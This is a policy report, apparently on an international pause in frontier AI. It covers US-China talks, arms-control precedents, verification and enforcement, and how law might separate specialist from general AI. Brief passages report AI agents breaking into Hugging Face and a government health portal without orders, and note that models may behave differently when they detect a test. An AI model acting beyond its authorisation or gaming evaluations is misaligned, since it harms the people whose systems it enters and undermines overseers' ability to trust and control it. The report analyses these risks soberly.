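These dates are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan chose the points, the monitoring price and the risks as examples, and says no evidence guides the values that countries place on survival and control. The example also assumes that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the frozen leader, but the leader still reaches the most advanced stage first after restarting. A more reliable conclusion than the dates is that a pause becomes easier to break the longer it lasts, if computing capacity keeps growing. Limiting the number of new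 chips as well as training would slow this process.

A 32% chance of detection may also be too low, since a secret programme would still escape detection about two times in three. Cutting that to one in ten at the start of the pause would take about three and a half times as much monitoring as both governments would pay for in the example. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, with its five-year pause from 2035, would therefore need much cheaper monitoring than Gan assumes, or governments that value the agreement more.

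### Would a slowdown help the rival?

Amodei thinks a pause is undesirable as well as infeasible. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI's benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He would rather have democracies set the pace and the United States work with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

The AI Futures Project replies that an American slowdown would also slow China, because China would have weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. American companies could use the time to improve their security, and might end up with a larger lead. China might choose to slow down too. If it didn't, the United States could speed up again before losing its lead. The AI Futures Project thinks a domestic slowdown could gain about a year at most, whereas an international agreement could gain years or even decades.

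Gan's model partly supports this argument, but its results depend heavily on which rule the leader adopts. It starts from the AI Futures Project's illustrative 75% risk of catastrophe from full-speed development, which rises to 80% when two countries race. If the leader limits capability research to 5% of its compute and uses 25% for safety, the global risk falls to 41%. The risk instead rises to 87% if the leader lets only older models help with AI research, and to 97% if it caps monthly risk. These last two rules slow the leader most when its models are very capable, so the follower catches up at the most dangerous stage. The AI Futures Project prefers to slow down late, because safety research is most valuable then. That may be right only if both countries slow down.

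Supporters of a joint halt think both powers would gain from it, since neither wants to lose control of AI. In Gan's simulation, a 12-month joint pause cuts the global risk from 80% to 27%. A pause by the leader alone does almost as well, at 29%, but if it lasts longer than 12 months, the follower overtakes. A 24-month joint pause cuts the risk to 7%, assuming the first country to finish can protect the world from the other's AI. Without that assumption, the risk after the same pause is 79%.

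Much of the disagreement is about how dangerous the technology is. In Gan's example, a country that advances alone has a 20% chance of catastrophe. If its government believed the chance was 34%, cheating would be worth no more than complying (0.66 × 5 − 0.8 = 2.5), so it would have no reason to cheat even without inspectors. Someone who thinks, like Amodei, that careful companies can make the risk small should expect a treaty to be harder to sustain. When Gan uses risks from a simulation in which full-speed development has a 25% chance of catastrophe, the agreement breaks down almost immediately at the assumed monitoring price.

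### China's position

Chinese leaders talk about AI safety more than they used to, but their public statements emphasise access and cooperation. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for "a just and equitable system for global AI governance", according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Attends the High-Level Meeting* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (The Daily Jagran, 2026) reports that he also urged countries to use open-source AI and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". Open release is hard to combine with a strict halt, because a release cannot be reversed.

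China's Foreign Ministry wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance but is also willing to keep talking to Washington directly, its spokesman Guo Jiakun said on September 28, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). Asked on November 16 about an AI declaration by the United States and nine other countries, another spokesperson, Mao Ning, called AI the common property of humanity and objected to closed, exclusive groups (Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026)). China would therefore probably resist an agreement that American allies had negotiated among themselves, the kind of agreement that Belfield's proposal for an AI agency envisages.

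Xi went further when he met President Trump three days later. The state newspaper Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that he said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told the newspaper that officials should now put the leaders' understandings into practice. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said Washington should deal with the friction caused by its new limits on renting chips abroad, which the Chinese government opposes.

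None of these statements calls for a cap on training. Even if the Chinese government wanted one, it might hesitate to propose it while China is behind, since a freeze would preserve the American lead. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally suspect that any American proposal to limit a capability is "a trap".

### What the two governments have agreed

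Sullivan had seen this suspicion in practice. After an initial meeting near San Francisco in 2023, American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. People who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese officials dismissed concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). But in November 2024 the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

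The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments in the spring of 2026. When Trump visited Beijing in May, he and Xi agreed to open a dialogue on AI between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. The discussion did not cover export controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

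During Xi's state visit to Washington a few days later, the two governments committed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up "a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which differ mainly in that the American one uses "super intelligence" for AI.

The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face and an Australian government health portal without anyone ordering it. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power grid the same way, Beijing might mistake it for a deliberate attack.

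The United States and China still have to decide what counts as an incident and who will answer calls. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that each government would first need a domestic system that makes companies report serious incidents. Only a few places in the United States, such as California, require such reports by law. The channel also does not limit what either country builds.

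When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, they agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. Bessent announced the agreement on television, but no written statement from the talks includes it (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Bessent also said that the understanding would not affect the competition for AI supremacy, and that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

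UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported in advance that the two governments had scheduled another round of AI talks for November 27. As of December 5, neither appears to have announced a result. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

The United States and China have not announced any limits on training, counts of chips or inspections. Trump also opposes global rules for AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, calls an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. But events since May show that a frightening model can change a government's position within weeks. A worse incident might shift positions further, though it could equally make each side suspect the other.

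### Four precedents

States have given up or limited dangerous technologies before, with mixed results.

**Nuclear weapons.** The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. President Kennedy had warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea tested its first weapon three years after announcing its withdrawal. Finke argues that states accepted intrusive inspections because they strongly believed nuclear war was an unacceptable danger. But the treaty mainly stopped other countries from following the five recognised nuclear powers. The Soviet arsenal kept growing until the 1980s, whereas an AI halt would have to restrain the countries leading in AI.

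**Ozone-depleting chemicals.** Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and every member of the United Nations has since joined. They have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it controls, and the ozone layer is recovering. Manufacturers could sell substitutes, members restricted trade with outsiders, and richer countries helped poorer ones pay for the change. Scientists could also detect cheating by measuring the air, which would not reveal a secret AI training run. In 2018 they reported that emissions of a banned chemical, CFC-11, were rising. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

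**Biological weapons.** The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 with no system of inspections. The Soviet Union helped to found it but secretly expanded its own weapons programme at about the same time, eventually employing tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government admitted the truth only in 1992. Western governments learned much of what they knew about the programme from a scientist who defected in 1989, more than a decade after the expansion. That such a large programme stayed hidden for so long is a reason not to rely too heavily on whistleblowers.

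**Editing human embryos.** No worldwide treaty forbids starting a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo, but many countries ban it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and in 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Few, if any, others are known to have repeated it. National laws and professional disapproval have therefore worked fairly well, but few people had much to gain from defying them.

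| | Who has to hold back | How visible cheating is | Economic value given up | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Dozens of states able to build them | Tests are obvious; small enrichment plants are not | Little | Protection by an ally; civil nuclear power |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Many manufacturers and users | High, through air samples | Moderate | Good and affordable |
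| Biological weapons | Any state with suitable laboratories | Low | Almost none | Other weapons |
| Embryo editing | Individual clinics and scientists | Low until someone announces a birth | Small so far | Embryo screening, for most couples |
| Frontier AI | Mainly companies in two states | High for the largest data centres, low for research | Potentially enormous | Existing models and specialist systems, for some uses |

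Frontier AI involves few actors, at least while training needs huge data centres, and this would make an agreement easier. But governments expect AI to be a major source of economic growth, which was not true of anything given up in the four precedents, and it also has obvious military uses. The Montreal Protocol had the best outcome of the four, but it is probably the weakest guide, because manufacturers could replace the banned chemicals with products that did the same job. There would be no such replacement for the abilities that a halt to frontier AI was meant to prevent.

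The biological weapons case shows that states can break an agreement that has no inspections, even when the banned weapon has little economic value. A limit on AI training would need much stronger checks, because AI's economic value would give states more reason to break it.

### When inspections are themselves a threat

Stronger checks can also make states less willing to sign. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that inspectors have to see enough to be sure a state is complying, but what they see may help a rival attack it. If one side needs to see more than the other can safely reveal, no agreement is possible, even when both would be better off with fewer weapons. One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Saddam Hussein's government obstructed UN inspectors, and American intelligence used the inspections to spy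 on his security services.

How much an AI inspection would help a rival depends on what the inspectors look at. A rival can already find the largest data centres by satellite, so letting it count the chips inside gives away relatively little. A map of the network, or details of the power supply and cooling, could help it sabotage the site. Training code would reveal the methods behind a country's lead. The United States is ahead, so it has more secrets to lose, while China may worry more about giving a stronger rival a list of targets.

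Gan's model leaves out this danger because its monitoring cost covers only the resources used. If the danger made monitoring seem twice as expensive to both governments, cooperation in the example would never begin. Automated checks would reduce the problem only if both governments trusted the equipment. The fully public research in Plan A would remove the need to guard methods, but the United States would lose whatever lead it gets from them.

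### Punishing a violator

The simplest way to punish cheating is to start racing again, but this threat deters only if the other side believes it. It is credible in Gan's main example, where restarting is better for the punishing state than waiting (1.0 versus 0.6). But when Gan uses the simulation's own figures, in which a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, the leading state would rather let the cheater proceed than race too. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research has made a race less deadly. A government that considers a race close to suicidal therefore has strong reason to sign a halt, but can't easily enforce it by threatening to race.

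Sanctions are less dangerous, but they have limited force between the United States and China. When the United States imposed tariffs in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, which many industries need, and supplies to the United States fell (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). Each country can also veto any UN Security Council measure against itself. Finke therefore assumes that great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputation, unless the signatories can switch off one another's data centres. Reputation matters more while countries still need to trade with one another, and Finke is unsure whether a state with very advanced AI would still need to.

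Military force is more plausible against a weaker country that refuses to join. MIRI's draft treaty cites the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites as a precedent, but those strikes did not end the dispute over Iran's nuclear program. In September 2026 the United States and China were still calling on Iran to keep its promise not to develop nuclear weapons, and an American war with Iran had greatly reduced shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, according to ABC News.

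An attack on a data centre in China or the United States would be an attack on a nuclear power. It might also be a mistake, because inspectors could misread unusual chip use as a forbidden training run. Even sabotage by hacking could lead the victim to respond with force, and the victim might not know whether a rival state or a runaway AI agent was responsible.

The AI Futures Project worries that if an agreement collapsed, both countries could immediately start developing AI with large stocks of chips they had not been using for that purpose. Its Plan A therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction", a counterpart to nuclear deterrence in which both sides stand to lose their chips. That would make leaving the agreement less attractive. But if either side thought it could destroy the other's chips and keep its own, it would have a reason to strike first in a crisis.

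## Can the law tell specialist systems from general ones?

The law can distinguish a specialist system such as a weather model from a general one such as ChatGPT, and European Union rules already do. Systems that combine specialist and general parts are much harder to classify, and they produced some of the most striking results of November 2026. Even a clear legal distinction would not separate dangerous systems from safe ones, because a specialist model can be dangerous and many general models are fairly harmless.

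### Four possible tests

| Test | Text that uses it | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | MIRI's draft treaty, which bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP | Every very large run, including specialist ones | General models that better methods make possible with less compute |
| Breadth of tasks | The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model | Chatbots and the models behind them | Dangerous models with one skill |
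| Intended use | The AI Act's high-risk rules; the draft treaty's research exemption | Systems sold for sensitive jobs | General models with a specialist label |
| Measured dangerous capability | The European Commission's power to designate models; OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Dangerous models of any size | Models nobody has trained yet; abilities that tests fail to reveal |

*General-purpose AI models*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, quotes the AI Act's definition. Under it, a general-purpose model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", regardless of how its developer sells it. A model that only spots faulty parts on a production line falls outside the definition, but the Act does not specify how many tasks count as a wide range.

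Under the rule of thumb in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. By the usual formula, that is enough compute to train a one-billion-parameter model, very small by today's standards, on about 17 trillion tokens. When the guidelines came out in July 2025, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the threshold and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

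The rule about outputs protects specialist models. Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider?* (2025), a law firm's guide, repeats two of the Commission's hypothetical examples of models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. Neither counts as general-purpose. One models weather patterns, so it generates no language or pictures. The other turns speech into text, so it generates language, but it does only that narrow job. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) from artificialintelligenceact.eu also lists models for gaming and for sharpening images as excluded.

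The rule of thumb works less well for a model that outputs robot movements. Such a model might handle hundreds of household tasks without generating any text. The Commission can depart from its rule in either direction, so it could still classify the model as general-purpose, but the developer would have trouble knowing that in advance.

The Act also leaves out models that a company uses only for research and development before they go on the market. Weil adds that purely internal use is generally exempt unless it is essential to a product or affects people's rights. The exemption makes sense in a law about products, but a law meant to restrict frontier development would have to drop it to cover models kept in-house.

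The AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, depend largely on a system's intended purpose. The boundaries of this category still need explaining, and the Commission published draft guidelines on them in May 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. Purpose is a weak test for restricting development because the developer chooses the label and could call its next general model a legal assistant.

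MIRI's draft treaty nevertheless relies partly on purpose when it exempts research on particular applications, such as climate modelling and robotics for specific tasks. The exemption covers only work that doesn't advance general abilities, so inspectors would have to look beyond a project's stated purpose. That could be difficult in robotics, where a better method for planning household chores might also help a model plan other things.

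Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do than how much compute they use, but they say nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They also concede that their definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining to exclude obviously safe software such as spellcheckers. In practice, the FLOP limits would largely determine which models are restricted, and a FLOP count doesn't show what a model is for.

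**Measured capability.** The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is among the most capable. A developer can dispute this, and the Commission can designate a model trained with less compute if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. However, Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines* reports that in 2025 the Commission's AI Office considered benchmarks "too immature" to identify reliably which models are general-purpose.

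Testing for one specific danger is easier than testing for generality. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, against 78.5% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Tests like this can distinguish models that a test of breadth would rate the same. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a July comparison by British and American government testers. The Chinese model Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of break-in on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the strongest closed models achieved it on an average of 20.

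That comparison used a single benchmark, and the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards. A law would have to specify such test conditions, because the same model can pass with its safeguards on and fail with them off. It would also have to handle models that behave differently when they detect a test.

### Which specialist models would pass a compute test?

Most well-known specialist models took far less compute to train than a frontier model. The figures below are Epoch AI's estimates or calculations from the chips and training times that the developers reported.

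| Model | What it does | Training FLOP | Under MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Predicts protein structures | About 3 × 10²¹ | No permission needed |
| GraphCast | Forecasts the weather | At most 2 × 10²² | Approval probably needed |
| AlphaFold 3 | Predicts structures of proteins and other molecules | About 4 × 10²² | Approval needed |
| GAIA-1 | Generates driving video | At most 4 × 10²² | Approval probably needed |
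| ESM3 | Designs proteins | About 1.1 × 10²⁴ | Banned unless exempt |
| Evo 2 | Models and designs DNA sequences | About 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Banned unless exempt |

All six systems fall below both California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The largest, Evo 2, used about one forty-fifth of California's threshold. The draft treaty's limits are much lower, so Google DeepMind might have needed written permission from American and Chinese inspectors to train GraphCast, its weather model.

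The treaty's exemptions for fields such as medicine and self-driving cars could spare some of these models, but either the United States or China could veto an exemption. The draft also does not clearly free exempt projects from the requirement to use approved methods, so a meteorologist with a new kind of network might need approval for both the method and the training run.

Driving is the hardest field to place in the table. GAIA-1, a 2023 research model from the British company Wayve, generates video and does not drive a car. Tesla and Waymo, Google's sister company, do not publish the training compute of their driving systems. Tesla said in early 2025 that it had finished a cluster of about 50,000 H100s. At the chip speed assumed earlier, a cluster that size would perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about six days. A driving model that cannot write text could therefore exceed the EU's compute threshold,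 but the AI Act would still not treat it as general-purpose.

### Three kinds of dependence

A specialist product can survive a ban on new general models and still suffer from it, depending on how its developer built it.

GraphCast was trained from scratch on decades of weather records and needs no language model. A ban on new general models would not affect it, and its developers could train a successor. MIRI's draft would still affect them indirectly, because it also restricts research on better AI chips and would leave weather forecasters with roughly today's hardware.

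Some specialist systems are adapted from general models. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) gives the example of Harvey and Thomson Reuters, which sell legal assistants based on OpenAI models that they fine-tune, or train further, on legal data. One of these assistants, CoCounsel, used about 30,000 legal questions that lawyers and engineers spent six months refining.

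Under a ban, the company behind such a product could still add new cases and correct mistakes, but it couldn't move to a more capable base model. The draft treaty would allow up to 10²³ FLOP for further training of existing models, which is plenty for these updates. If each of the 30,000 questions were 1,000 tokens long, training a trillion-parameter model on them once would take about 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.2% of the limit.

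The AI Act is more permissive. A company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, that would be about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, over 300 times the treaty's limit. This threshold is reasonable for deciding who must file paperwork, but in a ban it would let a company improve an existing frontier model a great deal and call the result an adaptation.

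Adapted models can be hard to recognise. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes GPT-4b micro, a model for designing proteins. OpenAI started from a smaller version of GPT-4o, according to a passage quoted in Hacker News' *Accelerating life sciences research*. Because GPT-4b micro looks like a specialist model trained from scratch, a regulator would need the training history to know that it was adapted.

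**A general model that calls specialist tools** plans the work and hands parts of it to other software. A ban would limit such a system, but developers could keep improving the tools and the model's instructions. The draft treaty's definition of training methods explicitly excludes techniques such as prompting, which don't change the model.

These improvements can be large. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra used robotic arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, it succeeded in five of ten attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. The experimenters, a group called Robocurve, then kept the same model but let it adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once. It succeeded in all ten attempts, the median time fell to four minutes, and the AI cost per attempt fell from $164 to under $13.

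### Protein design

Scientists usually design a protein in stages, using different specialist models for different stages. They choose a shape that should do the job, then find a sequence of amino acids (a protein's building blocks) that will fold into it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that a general model can now do much of this work with reasoning and ordinary code.

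In the main experiment, GPT-6.2 received the structures of five target proteins and wrote code to generate shapes for small proteins that would attach to them. A specialist model, SolubleMPNN, then proposed the sequences, and other specialist models helped choose which candidates to make. OpenAI's partner Onava tested 322 of them in the lab and found that 35, or 10.9%, attached to their targets. Of those 35, 18 attached to one target and only one attached to another, according to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026).

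The original study of RFdiffusion, a specialist model that generates protein shapes, reported higher success rates, though these depend on how strictly researchers filter candidates before testing. In a computer test of building proteins around given features, 43.7% of designs from OpenAI's latest internal model met the criteria, compared with 27.8% of RFdiffusion's. But the GPT-6 models were still clearly weak at predicting a complete protein's structure.

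The classification depends on the legal test. GPT-6.2 is general if judged by the breadth of its abilities, but designing a drug candidate is a specialist use. A ban on training new general models would leave GPT-6.2, RFdiffusion and SolubleMPNN in use, and would allow better versions of RFdiffusion and SolubleMPNN. The stronger internal model already exists but is not on sale, so whether it could be sold would depend on whether the law restricted training or release.

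General models from more than one company already compete with some specialist models. UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*, summarising a report in *Nature*, describes a test in which Anthropic's latest Claude models predicted sequences of little-known bacterial proteins better than specialist protein models did. Joy Jiao, OpenAI's head of life sciences research, says in the same report that key stages still need specialised systems. Martin Pačesa, a structural biologist at the University of Zurich, expects specialist models to keep an edge on most individual tasks. A ban would therefore probably slow protein design rather than stop it, and researchers would lose some of the convenience of directing the whole process in plain language.

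### Self-driving cars

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from advanced AI, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, discuss why companies build products such as self-driving cars as narrow systems. A car has to learn from failures under real conditions, which takes time, and the public may not want to be test subjects. Narayanan adds that mistakes have serious consequences, so a system that is usually right is not good enough.

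Driving is less clearly a specialist use than this suggests. Waymo said in December 2025 that it had used Google's general model Gemini to train the part of its driving model that interprets rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead, where broad knowledge of the world helps. Waymo also trains the smaller models that run in its cars on the outputs of larger ones.

A ban on new general models would not take Waymo's cars off the road. Waymo could keep collecting data and training its own models, but the part derived from Gemini would rely on an ageing base model. The draft treaty's exemption for self-driving vehicles might allow a large training run for driving, but it would be strange to read it as letting Google train a new Gemini because cars would benefit. Regulators would have to decide how much text and general video a "driving" run could include before it counted as a general one.

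Cotra raises the possibility that general training on games, code and simulations will carry over to messier real tasks. If it does, the most efficient way to build a good driving system might be to build a good general model first. The exemption would then either let developers build general models or have no practical effect. Narayanan agrees that such carry-over would count against his view that the real world limits the speed of AI development.

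### Robots

In November 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, tested how well nine general models could control a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints. The models wrote code to direct the robot, while a separate controller kept it balanced. Each model had five practice runs per task and was then tested with altered rooms and lighting. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, completing 61 of its 100 attempts.

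The results varied greatly by task. All nine models got full marks for navigating a warehouse, and Astra also did perfectly on a toy piano. None got any laundry into a washing machine, and they placed a total of five dishes in 90 dishwasher trials. Laurente-Ticong reports that grasping was a persistent problem.

Anthropic found a similar division in its experiments. Language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised an already trained controller. Commercial robots use the same arrangement. Epoch AI notes that the robot maker Figure has connected its machines to OpenAI's models to help the robots understand tasks.

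A ban would thus let the controller improve but not the planner. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* gives some idea of what the planner contributes. On RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks, an earlier version of Astra briefly had the best average of any model, including specialist robot models. It did very well on knowledge tasks, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number, but struggled with precise movements. The best specialists had the opposite strengths, and a few more precision tasks could have changed the ranking.

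A ban would do little harm to makers of factory robots that repeat one precise movement, but much more to makers of household robots that must understand unfamiliar requests. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, points out that general models are slow to respond and may be less reliable than established robot systems. This gives makers of safety-critical robots a reason to keep specialist controllers even without a ban.

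### Specialist does not mean safe

Biological design tools are the clearest example of specialist systems that can be dangerous. A model that can design a medicine may also be able to design a toxin. In 2022 the drug-discovery company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that, in a test, its software generated 40,000 potentially toxic molecules in under six hours, including some known nerve agents. The company made none of them. In 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked. As a precaution, Evo's developers had excluded viruses that infect humans from the training data.

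President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, took account of this. It required developers to report general models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. ESM3 and Evo 2 would both exceed the lower threshold. A law that exempted specialist systems would instead give biological tools less scrutiny than chatbots.

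A dangerous design is still far from a weapon, because someone has to make it in a laboratory. Rather than pause AI, Narayanan would control the physical steps, for example by screening orders for materials and checking who the customers are. These controls work whichever kind of model produced the design. General models can reduce the skill needed to use specialist tools, so restricting only one kind of model would leave part of the risk in place. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model excelled at reproducing published biological AI tools and carrying out protein-design work when OpenAI's biological filters were off.

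Frontier models cause concern because they combine generality with great competence and the ability to act for a long time without supervision. Generality alone is not dangerous. A billion-parameter model may count as general-purpose under European law, even though it is bad at answering questions, translating and writing poems. Scher and colleagues consider models trained with about 10²² FLOP innocuous so far, however general they are.

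### Building tools instead of agents

*Keep the Future Human*, a 2025 essay by Anthony Aguirre, argues that AI becomes hardest to control when it is highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once. Aguirre is a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. He wants companies to build "Tool AI" that lacks at least one of these properties. For example, a protein model can be highly capable without being general, and a system that answers questions on any subject doesn't have to act on its own.

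Aguirre proposes to enforce this with limits on compute and strict legal liability for systems that combine all three properties. Developers of narrower or more passive systems would face lighter rules, which would give them a financial reason to keep their systems that way. His suggested training cap of 10²⁷ FLOP is about twice the compute of the largest known run. It would not have stopped any model described here, so enforcement would at first depend mostly on the liability rules.

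Other proposals draw the line between tools and agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler suggested that a collection of AI services, each with a limited task, could provide most of what people want from a single general agent. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a safe alternative called "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. It would be extremely general, so a law that exempted only specialist models would forbid it. Legislators who want to allow tools but not agents need a test of autonomy, and none of the four tests above measures autonomy directly.

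The main practical objection is that general models are catching up with specialist ones or replacing them. OpenAI argues that a scientist can switch a general model from one protein task to another by changing the prompt, whereas specialist models may need new software or more training. A company can also spread the cost of a general model over thousands of uses, while the developer of a specialist tool has to recover its costs from one field and may lose customers to a chatbot that does the job almost as well.

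The cases above support this objection only in part. The general models did best where a task needed broad knowledge or flexible instructions, and they relied on specialist software for sequences, balance or precise movement. Much of that software could keep improving under a policy of building tools. The policy would be least attractive for jobs that are hard only because they are so varied, such as running an office or a household.

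Keeping tools from becoming agents may be harder than building the tools. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that users will want tools to act for them, because checking and carrying out every suggestion by hand is slow. A customer can make an agent from two parts that are not agents by connecting a question-answering system to a program that carries out its answers and reports back. A regulator that approved the system as a tool would then have to watch what customers attached to it.

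## Which activities depend on frontier general models?

Software engineering, security work, mathematics and AI research depend most on the newest general models. Customer service, office work, medical diagnosis and tutoring also use general models, but many of the measured benefits came from models that are now more than a year old. Weather forecasting, fraud detection and several other established uses of AI run on specialist systems and would continue almost unchanged without general models.

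### Who uses general models

More than a billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). At work, they are more than twice as likely to ask it to complete a task or create something, such as a text or an analysis, as they are outside work, where they mostly ask for information. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that the work-related share of messages on personal accounts fell steadily from July 2024 to December 2025. The data leave out company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so this decline doesn't show that people used AI less at work. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) acknowledges that the data probably understate business and technical use.

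In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations with Claude by what they produced. Explanations were the most common (17%), followed by documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Code and other technical work made up about a sixth, but this count excludes Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. People in computing and mathematical jobs account for roughly 30% of Claude's use but only 4% of American employment.

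Official figures for businesses are lower than one might expect from these numbers. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in any business function during the past two weeks. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share at 17 to 20% between December and May. The share had reached 24.6% by early October, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Among companies with at least 250 employees, it was about 41%, according to Willison's calculation from the bureau's data in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

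Other measures are much higher. CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* reports a Census survey in which about 55% of workers said they used AI on the job. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product by September. That figure appears to come from Ramp, a company that manages other firms' spending, and its customers may adopt new software more readily than most businesses. The Census rate for businesses also counts every firm equally, regardless of size. Weighting firms by employment raised that rate from 18% to 32% around the start of 2026, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026).

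Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found that 52% of the businesses using AI applied it to sales and marketing, 45% to strategy and 41% to IT. Production and distribution were among the least common uses. Two-thirds used AI only to help with tasks that people still did.

Heavy use is concentrated in a few companies. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* ranks its business customers by how much text and code its models produce per active user. In June, the top 10% got 8.3 times as much per user as companies in the middle of the ranking, up from 2.6 times in January. A restriction would therefore affect some companies far more than others in the same industry.

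### What usage data cannot show

None of these figures shows whether an older or more specialised model would have done the job. Asking the newest ChatGPT for a recipe counts as much as asking it for a new drug target, though the recipe hardly requires a frontier model. The Census question is even less precise. Its examples of AI include machine learning and voice recognition, so a company that uses only a specialist system can answer yes.

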